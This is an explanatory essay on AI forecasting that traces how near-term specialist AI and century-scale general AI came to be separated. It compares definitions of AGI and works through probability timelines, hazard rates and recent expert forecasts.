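# Near-term and long-term horizons in AI forecasting: specialist AI within a decade, human-level general AI within a century

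## Where the ten-year and hundred-year horizons come from

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have often been about either specialist AI in the next decade or human-level general AI in the next century. Specialist AI means systems built for one task or field, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Companies already sell such systems, so a forecaster can look at what hospitals or carmakers are trying out today and estimate what will be in common use in about ten years. Human-level general AI (general AI or AGI for short) means AI that matches or beats people across nearly all tasks of some stated kind. For most of the field's history nobody knew how to build that, and people who were willing to date it at all tended to put it somewhere in the next hundred years.

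In a hospital, a program that marks possible fractures on an X-ray is specialist AI, and a typical forecast would have most radiology departments using one within ten years. General AI would be a machine that could read the X-ray, explain it to the patient, do the hospital's accounts and then learn to draft its contracts, all about as well as the staff who do those jobs now. Its arrival is much harder to date because forecasters have no earlier version on the market whose progress they could follow.

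A forecast's horizon is the stretch of future time it covers, here about ten years or about a hundred. In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives. People often summarize it by its median date, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone with a median date of 2040 for general AI may still see a one-in-ten chance of its arriving by 2030. General-purpose AI means a system that handles many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each one. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is general-purpose. Whether systems like it also count as general AI depends on the definition, and people use several.

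The split mattered because people used it to decide who should work on what. They left the harms from AI already in use, such as biased decisions and surveillance, to regulators, and general AI to a small number of long-range researchers. The ten-year and hundred-year figures are a simplification, though. Alan Turing, who was not separating specialist from general AI, looked fifty years ahead in 1950 and a hundred in 1952. James Lighthill looked twenty-five years ahead in 1972, and a panel convened by Stanford University looked fifteen years ahead in 2016.

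### Turing's fifty years and his hundred

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with an "imitation game". In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

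His forecast was more modest than that question. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. Turing gave no figure for how often a man succeeds at the game, so it is unclear whether this would have met his own standard. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester computer he described in the same paper.

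Two years later, Turing gave a much longer forecast for a much harder test. He made it in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and other colleagues, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who has studied the surviving script, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. That is fair if passing means surviving unlimited questioning, but Turing did publish a fifty-year forecast for the five-minute game.

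The year 2000 passed without the machine Turing had forecast. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had effectively passed the Turing test, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*. Turing's hundred-year date falls in 2052 at the earliest. Both dates concern a machine that can talk about anything, so both are forecasts of broad ability, but the later one sets a higher standard. The higher standard added at least fifty years, and differing standards still separate forecasts when forecasters compare dates for "general AI" without first comparing definitions.

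### Lighthill's separate verdicts

In 1972, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, judged specialist and general AI systems separately. The Science Research Council, then the main funder of British university science, wanted advice on a growing number of AI grant applications, so its chairman asked Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding before writing his survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report*, the volume he published with Sutherland and colleagues in 1973.

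Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The practical part, which he called "advanced automation", aimed to build machines that replace people for specific purposes, such as recognising printed characters or working out chemical structures. The scientific part used computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third part was supposed to connect the other two. He called it "building robots", and stretched the label to cover programs for chess, stacking toy blocks and general problem solving. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two parts, and very little in the third.

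Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively, and a general method soon has too many possibilities to search. A specialised program can avoid most of the search if its designers put in enough human knowledge of the subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that listed plausible structures for a molecule from its mass spectrum. It worked because its makers had studied in great detail how chemical structures affect the spectra. So he found the evidence "to some extent encouraging" for highly specialised programs but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones, which he thought seemed "as remote as ever."

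He then looked ahead twenty-five years. He expected applied work to grow closer to the industries that used it, and AI to break apart as a single field. He refused to discuss anything after the year 2000 because he thought such speculation was too uncertain to guide research decisions. But some of the scientists who wrote to him suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

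Lighthill was right about general systems for the twenty-five years he was willing to discuss, but his record on specialist tasks is worse. He described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, and machines now do it routinely. He also noted that chess masters easily beat the best programs of the day. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, just within that period.

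Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the reply in the same volume that bears most on the split. He argued that the work Lighthill dismissed was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and that the applied work would struggle without it. If he was right, a funder could not support the specialist side and abandon the general side, because useful products would eventually depend on both. British funders acted on Lighthill's view. According to the archive that republished his report, the report set off "a massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and their funding body.

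### A hundred-year study with a fifteen-year forecast

The phrase "one hundred years" entered the subject separately, through the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz started in 2014 and which has an endowment at Stanford. It followed a study in 2008 and 2009, when Horvitz was president of the main American association for AI research and brought together a group of experts who met at Asilomar in California. Their subgroups treated near-term developments and long-term possibilities as separate topics. A new AI100 panel is meant to report every five years for at least a century. The hundred years is therefore the planned life of the study, and nobody at AI100 offered it as a date for general AI.

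The first AI100 panel, seventeen people led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016. The report forecast AI's role in a typical North American city fifteen years ahead, covering eight areas of life that included transport, healthcare and employment. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), the panel had instructions to identify likely advances and then specify the engineering, policy and legal work they called for.

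The AI100 panel expected more self-driving cars, better medical diagnosis and robots that deliver packages. It reasoned from AI as it then existed. The panel found no "general purpose" AI and observed that each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction," so it forecast AI's uses in the city one at a time. It wrote little about general AI, and most of that was dismissive. The panel thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible.

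Even near-term developments proved hard to predict. In 2016 the panel wrote that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace". In 2021 a new panel wrote in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* that the rapid progress people had predicted in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize", although such vehicles were running in selected places.

The 2021 panel also judged that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems", and it listed independent mathematical discovery among the open challenges. AI systems have since made such discoveries. But in its report, published fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, the panel had already singled out transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and described progress towards single systems that learn to solve problems in many fields without extensive retraining.

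### Why the split seemed sensible before 2022

Dividing the subject this way was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Specialist systems were on sale and doing damage that a regulator could investigate. General AI had no agreed design, so there was nothing to inspect and little to extrapolate from. If every application needed years of its own research, as the 2016 panel believed, a forecaster could learn very little from success at chess or speech recognition about when one machine would do everything. Engineers, lawyers and social scientists also studied the systems in use, while a separate and much smaller group thought about general AI.

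In an April 2025 post on her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, recalled how these camps argued before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once, because safety research, international agreement on what not to build, and better security at AI companies could take decades. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence of very advanced AI arriving any time soon, say in the next 30 years, and wanted attention to go to bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Some of them treated general AI as a matter for later, and others called it science fiction.

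In Toner's view, this debate made sense whichever side was right. That is understandable, because the two camps disagreed about the date but both assumed that it should settle the priority. Even the "short" camp now looks cautious. Its bold position was ten to twenty years, so even the people most worried about general AI mostly placed it outside the ten-year horizon, and specialist AI was almost the only kind expected within it. Toner mentions a 2016 post with an 8,500-word defence of the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

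People were still being sorted by horizon after the conditions that had made this sensible were gone. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) complained of a "growing divide" in the field between people who focus on short-term implications and people who focus on long-term ones. As leaders of AI100, they held that both are critically important, and their ten recommendations covered disinformation and jobs as well as catastrophic loss of control.

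### What has changed by December 2026

General-purpose systems now write software, translate and answer medical questions, so much specialist work no longer needs a purpose-built system, and many forecasts put general AI within the ten-year horizon. What counts as a short or long timeline has shifted accordingly. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example of short timelines. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly by 2030. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which would once have counted as a short timeline. The shift may be less widespread than it looks to people in the AI world. One reader who replied to Toner's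 post on the Effective Altruism Forum said that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. Ord himself gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 years to 100. A single careful forecast thus spans both of the old horizons, and evidence is needed to judge whether it still makes sense to pair specialist AI with the near one and general AI with the far one.

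## What separates specialist AI from human-level general AI

People who call an AI system "general" may mean that it has breadth (it handles many kinds of task), skill (it does them as well as skilled people do), or the ability to learn tasks its makers never prepared it for. Most adults have all three to some degree, and forecasters who imagined a human-level machine tended to assume it would have all three.

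The split between the ten-year and hundred-year horizons rested on a contrast between the specialist systems of 2016, which each did one job, and general AI, which people expected to do every job well and learn new ones by itself. This left no obvious place for a broad but mediocre system, which is what companies built next. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals for Google DeepMind in September 2023. They thought the chatbots matched a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple code, but were only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most other tasks, including mathematics.

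A system can also have some of these properties without the others. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and became better than any human, but it can only play board games. A translation program can be excellent without learning anything after its release. The engineer Eric Drexler complained in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the usual definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence".

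With language models, learning is the hardest of the three to judge. They can pick up a task from a few examples in the user's instructions, but they are weaker at retaining what they learn. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured AI systems against the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

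### The main definitions

Four definitions recur in the forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). Each respondent answered about only one. The third is a test from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. The fourth is "Competent AGI", one level on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed.

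| Definition | Core wording | What it allows or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Leaves out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Respondents were to "think feasibility, not adoption". |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable" | Machines that "could be built" are enough. They must do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. |
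| Forecasting Research Institute's test | A system on sale outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | Allows failure on up to 10% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and a running cost up to five times that of human labour. |
| Competent AGI | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on most cognitive tasks | Must be able to learn new skills. Has no cost limit and need not be on sale. Leaves out physical work. |

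An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) could also do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet the researchers' median date for FAOL was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's wording doesn't require deployment. More likely, people answer differently when they picture a whole occupation disappearing than when they picture a list of tasks.

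The name HLMI can mislead, because Sarma and colleagues also use it for a definition from an older survey, under which machines need only match an ordinary person in most professions. That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard of skill based on how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals improve with AI's help. Its test is otherwise easier to meet than HLMI. A system can pass even if it costs three times as much as a person. It can also pass if it leaves a tenth of every office job undone and cannot lift a box, though such a system would fall well short of FAOL.

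Morris and colleagues proposed five levels of AI performance instead of a single threshold: Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent, Expert (90th percentile of skilled adults), Exceptional (99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few tasks does not raise it.

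The ladder divides skill more finely than breadth. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for presenting generality as either "narrow" or "general", as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. They instead proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests. This gives considerable discretion to a company whose own products are on the ladder.

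Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI. The first, "capability existence", is when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. The second, "operational deployment", is when widely used products or workflows include it. The third, the onset of societal transformation, is when its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. HLMI, FAOL and Competent AGI all concern capability, while the Forecasting Research Institute's test comes close to deployment because the system has to be on sale. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

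### Chess engines and protein models

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any human. It doesn't meet the definitions of HLMI or FAOL, or pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because chess is one task and all three cover every task or every occupation of some kind. Morris and colleagues class it as "Superhuman Narrow AI", the highest level in their narrow column. Superhuman chess passed RAND's capability and deployment stages long ago, since players train with engines every day. Forecasters can't infer from this when general AI will reach the same stages.

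AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is classified the same way. Morris and colleagues also put it at the top of the narrow column, though a scale of human percentiles fits it poorly. Biologists usually determine these shapes by experiment, so there are hardly any human predictors to rank it against. The label "specialist" describes a system's range and is a poor guide to its importance. AlphaFold is much narrower than most chatbots but has been far more useful to science.

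### A collection of specialist services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a harder case. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI services could take over more and more of it, including building new services. The collection could then extend itself to whatever people wanted done. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. He wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence" in the slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

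A collection of specialist AI services that covered most of the work people do would not meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task. A fuller collection could meet it, because the definition refers to "machines" in the plural and so doesn't require any single machine to do everything. Full automation of labor (FAOL) would be even easier for a collection to meet, because a separate machine for each occupation would be enough. A collection that could build its own missing services might qualify for FAOL before it had built them.

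A collection of specialist AI services fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test if it leaves out even one mainly non-physical occupation. Even if it covered them all, the test is about "a commercially available AI system", and it is unclear whether services from fifty companies count as one system. Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, not how they work, so the collection might count as Competent AGI, but it would have to include a service that develops new services, because otherwise it could not learn. The collection best fits the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and would meet it if the services ran with enough autonomy. It would also have passed RAND's deployment stage, since people would already be using the services.

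If general AI arrived as a collection of specialist products, it would have no launch date. Each product would have a short forecast, but together they would form the general AI that people had placed a century away. So far, companies have mostly worked in the opposite direction, adapting one general model to translation, programming or medical questions. Both routes blur the distinction between specialist and general AI, which the two forecasts depend on.

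### A theorem prover that miscounts mugs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported how 18 leading models did on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

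The team at Google wrote 136 questions with three close variants of each. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people had solved it and at least one model had got it wrong during development. Each model answered all 544 versions six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The team used the repeated answers to calculate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, and the best five averaged 86 per cent.

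Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the team cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its sixteen-answer score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on vision questions.

These results do not show that the models cannot see. Individual people got 91 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try across all the versions. Nobody asked a person to answer sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent. The models also worked without tools, and an agent that could enlarge part of a picture might do better.

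Harder vision tests show bigger gaps. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 62 per cent of the counting questions were ones that every model got wrong in an earlier round of testing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with opposite kinds of tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. A language model's abilities therefore look uneven compared with a person's, and vice versa.

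A theorem-proving agent with this weakness fails HLMI and FAOL, if only because it cannot do physical work. It probably fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test as well. The 10 per cent allowance would cover some miscounted mugs, but the system has to pass in every mainly non-physical occupation, and some of those, such as radiology, involve a lot of looking at images. On the DeepMind ladder it is plausibly at least Competent AGI, since the level depends on performance across most cognitive tasks and neither the proof nor the miscounted mugs would change it.

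It is debatable whether the agent can learn new skills well enough, and no standard test settles it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the ladder, concludes that existing tests "fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition". Companies have widely deployed language-model agents, but whether that counts as deploying AGI in RAND's stages depends on which definition of AGI one has already chosen.

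### Does uneven ability make a single threshold meaningless?

Some researchers argue that "when will AGI arrive?" is a bad question. If a system can be expert at programming and still fail at elementary physical reasoning, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine its abilities into one measure. For example, two systems could each handle 90 per cent of office tasks but fail at different ones.

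Sarma and colleagues reply that uneven abilities do not undermine a definition of AGI that requires expert-level performance on all tasks, because either the best people are still ahead on some task or they are not. They concede that unevenness makes progress towards AGI hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how hard the remaining domains are.

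Sarma and colleagues' reply is a good defence of HLMI, but it does not cover definitions that say "most", including their own working definition of AI that can do "most economically valuable work". Someone has to decide which tasks such a definition leaves out and how much each task counts, and those choices can change the date at which AI meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute's test is better because it at least fixes the share of tasks and applies that share to each occupation separately.

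### Is general AI already here?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argue that it does. They take general intelligence to mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, they begin by removing requirements that people do not meet either. Nobody is free of error or competent at everything, and Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to move.

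Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence. The first is holding an adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans ever reach the third. Nine months later, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis gave AI a claim to part of the third level as well.

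The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen uses a single human being as the standard for general intelligence, arguing that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the whole workforce, which no individual human could match. Someone can therefore agree with Chen and still expect HLMI to be decades away.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of the term. They argue that it originally meant flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of this. They also think that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one comparison, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings,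 but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

Part of the critics' case against Chen and colleagues is now out of date. They attributed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems to fast search and recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems were merely obscure, which is hard to say of the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaint about reliability has held up better, since even the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* fell short of sixteen out of sixteen on about one question in thirteen. The two sides now largely disagree over which sense of "general" matters. Chen and colleagues judge generality by breadth and skill, and reject demands for perfect reliability or instant learning as more than anyone asks of a person. Their critics think dependable performance on new problems is what matters.

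Toby Ord, in his Forethought essay, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can see that their route goes through the cloud, so they pack ropes, but once they reach the first haze they cannot tell whether they are inside it yet. Ord would set the bar for AGI "a bit higher" than the *Nature* article does, but he agrees that whether AGI has arrived is already debatable. He concludes that the idea becomes less helpful as AGI gets closer, not that it was useless.

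Disagreement over where general AI begins matters more for short forecasts than for long ones. A five-year difference mattered little when general AI seemed fifty or a hundred years away, but for someone whose median date is five years away, it is as long as the whole forecast. Ord suggests forecasting large effects instead, such as when AI will have made half of all people permanently unemployable.

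## What "within a decade" and "within a century" say about probability

The phrases "within a decade" and "within a century" give a period without a probability. Someone who expects general AI within a century may think that 51 per cent likely or 99 per cent likely, and may or may not think it could come next year. A full timeline includes all of this information, but people usually quote only a summary, such as the median date, and any summary omits some of it.

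### How to read a timeline

Take an imaginary forecaster who gives these chances for general AI, on some fixed definition, at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance of arriving in the period | Chance of having arrived by its end | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% | 15% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% | 14% |
| 2032 to 2060 | 40% | 90% | about 5% on average |
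| After 2060, or never | 10% | | |

The median date is 2031, when the running total reaches 50 per cent. The most likely year, or mode, is 2028, because no other year has as much as 15 per cent. Even so, the forecaster thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that general AI will have arrived by the end of 2028. The 80 per cent interval is 2028 to 2060, from the date when the total passes 10 per cent to the date when it reaches 90 per cent, which leaves a 10 per cent chance on either side.

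The yearly hazard is the chance that general AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. The forecaster gives a 12 per cent chance that it arrives in 2029 and an 80 per cent chance that it does not arrive in 2027 or 2028. Dividing 12 by 80 gives a hazard of 15 per cent for 2029. Similarly, few people die at 103 because few live that long, but those who do have a high chance of dying at that age.

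Most timelines for general AI are lopsided. The earliest possible date is today and there is no latest possible date, so the probability is concentrated in the nearer years and tapers off over the later ones. This puts the median later than the most likely year.

### From a century to a decade

A forecast for the next hundred years implies something about the next ten. Call the chance of general AI within 100 years p, so that the chance of getting through the century without it is 1 − p. If the hazard is the same every year, each of the ten decades is equally hard to get through, and the chance of getting through one of them is the tenth root of 1 − p. The chance of general AI within ten years is therefore

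1 − (1 − p)^(1/10).

If the hazard, meaning the chance that general AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already, is constant, then a 50 per cent chance of general AI within a century implies about a 7 per cent chance within the first decade, and a 90 per cent chance implies about 21 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of general AI within a century but dismisses the next ten years therefore needs a reason to think the hazard is low now and will rise later.

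The hazard, meaning the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, may not be constant. Suppose the chance of arrival within a century is 50 per cent. If the hazard starts near zero and climbs by the same amount each year, the chance within ten years is under 1 per cent. If the hazard is instead about 1.7 per cent a year for two decades and a quarter of that afterwards, the chance within ten years is 16 per cent.

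Forecasters have arguments for both a rising and a falling hazard (the chance that general AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already). The hazard would rise if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. The hazard would fall if the resources behind recent progress stopped growing so quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect slower growth in both training compute and human research labour, before counting any help from AI. On that view, if the current surge of investment doesn't produce general AI, the chance of it arriving in any given year will be lower afterwards.

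Past failure is another reason to expect a falling hazard. Davidson (2021) considered Laplace's rule of succession in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Under this rule, after n failed attempts, the next attempt has a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. If each year since 1956, when the field got its name, counts as one attempt, then 64 failures give a hazard of 1 in 66, or about 1.5 per cent, and another 80 would lower it to 0.7 per cent. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of building general AI in their first year. Davidson found severe problems with the rule and replaced it with a family of rules that let the user choose the first-year chance.

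Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) put the probability of human-level general AI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. These were central estimates, and other plausible inputs gave 1 to 18 per cent for 2036. If the chance were the same each year, 20 per cent by 2100 would mean only about 4 per cent by 2036. The report's 2036 estimate is about twice that, partly because rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and in computing power raised the chance of an early arrival.

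### Working through an expert panel's figures

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that general AI, by the institute's test, would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives unconditional chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

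| By | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Chance overall | Average yearly hazard since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

These experts' median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century. They give that an 80 per cent chance, so their overall probability is 40 per cent by 2050 and reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 per cent before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

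The hazard in the table rises until the middle of the century and then falls. If it is constant until 2039, the panel's forecast implies about a 16 per cent chance of general AI within the old ten-year horizon, even though the panel's headline date is 24 years away. The chance is lower if the hazard rises over that period.

These overall figures are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two separate questions, and any one expert may not have given both answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 per cent, and the chance of arrival by 2039, given arrival before 2100, at 25, 10 and 40 per cent. The medians, 80 and 25 per cent, multiply to 20 per cent, but the experts' own overall chances of arrival by 2039 are 15, 8 and 38 per cent, with a median of 15 per cent.

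The probability reported for a date also depends on whether the survey answers are combined using the mean or the median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found that medians gave lower chances than means for early dates and higher chances for late ones. The researchers' estimates of the chance that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty, so an average of about 50 per cent would describe few of them.

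The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that general AI exists, but the panel could take years to agree that a system already on sale counts as general AI.

### Timelines that span both horizons

A single person's timeline can be nearly as broad as a whole panel's. Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and his Forethought essay adds a chance of about 1 in 5 within five years. These figures imply an annual hazard of roughly 4% for the first five years, between 6% and 7% from then until 2038, and less than 2% after that.

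Interpolating between those points puts Ord's probability at a little over 40 per cent for the next ten years, slightly less than 50 per cent for the following ninety, and 10 per cent for a later date or never. Someone who knew only his 90 per cent for the century and applied the constant-hazard formula would have got 21 per cent for the first decade, about half of what he believes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the AI Futures Project, is one of the best-known people with short timelines. Ord describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

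Ord divides this distribution by American presidential terms, with 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. A person famous for short timelines therefore left about a quarter of the probability for 2037 or later. The hazard peaks early here as well. If the current term ends without such an AI, the chance that it arrives in the next term is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49 per cent. If the next term also ends without one, the chance for the following term is 35 per cent.

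Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI of this kind will arrive before 2028. They cite the METR report as their biggest single reason. Their range assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it needs the same adjustment as the panel's "if". A forecaster who gives 50 per cent on that assumption, and sees a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028, would give 40 per cent overall.

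### A date can be near and still uncertain

Astronomers have no real doubt that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, 35 years from now. A forecaster whose median date for general AI was also 2061 would be looking just as far ahead, but with far less certainty. Forecasts with the same median date can differ in uncertainty because uncertainty depends on how widely the distribution spreads around the median.

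A forecast with a near median date can still be very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median was January 2030, less than four years ahead, but his 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an interval from January 2027 to April 2030. The upper ends of their intervals were about forty years apart, even though their medians differed by only about two years.

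Brendan Halstead's forecast in the same post shows one way such long tails arise. According to the AI Futures Project, its model gave a 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident, partly because the model might have left something out, and lowered them to 60 and 80 per cent. This roughly doubled the chance that automated coding would not arrive by January 2035, although his median was only January 2029.

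Someone who has no idea when general AI will arrive should give some probability to near dates as well as far ones. If they treated every year of the next hundred as equally likely, they would give 10 per cent to the next ten. So general AI need not be a long way off just because nobody knows when it will arrive, though people sometimes reason this way.

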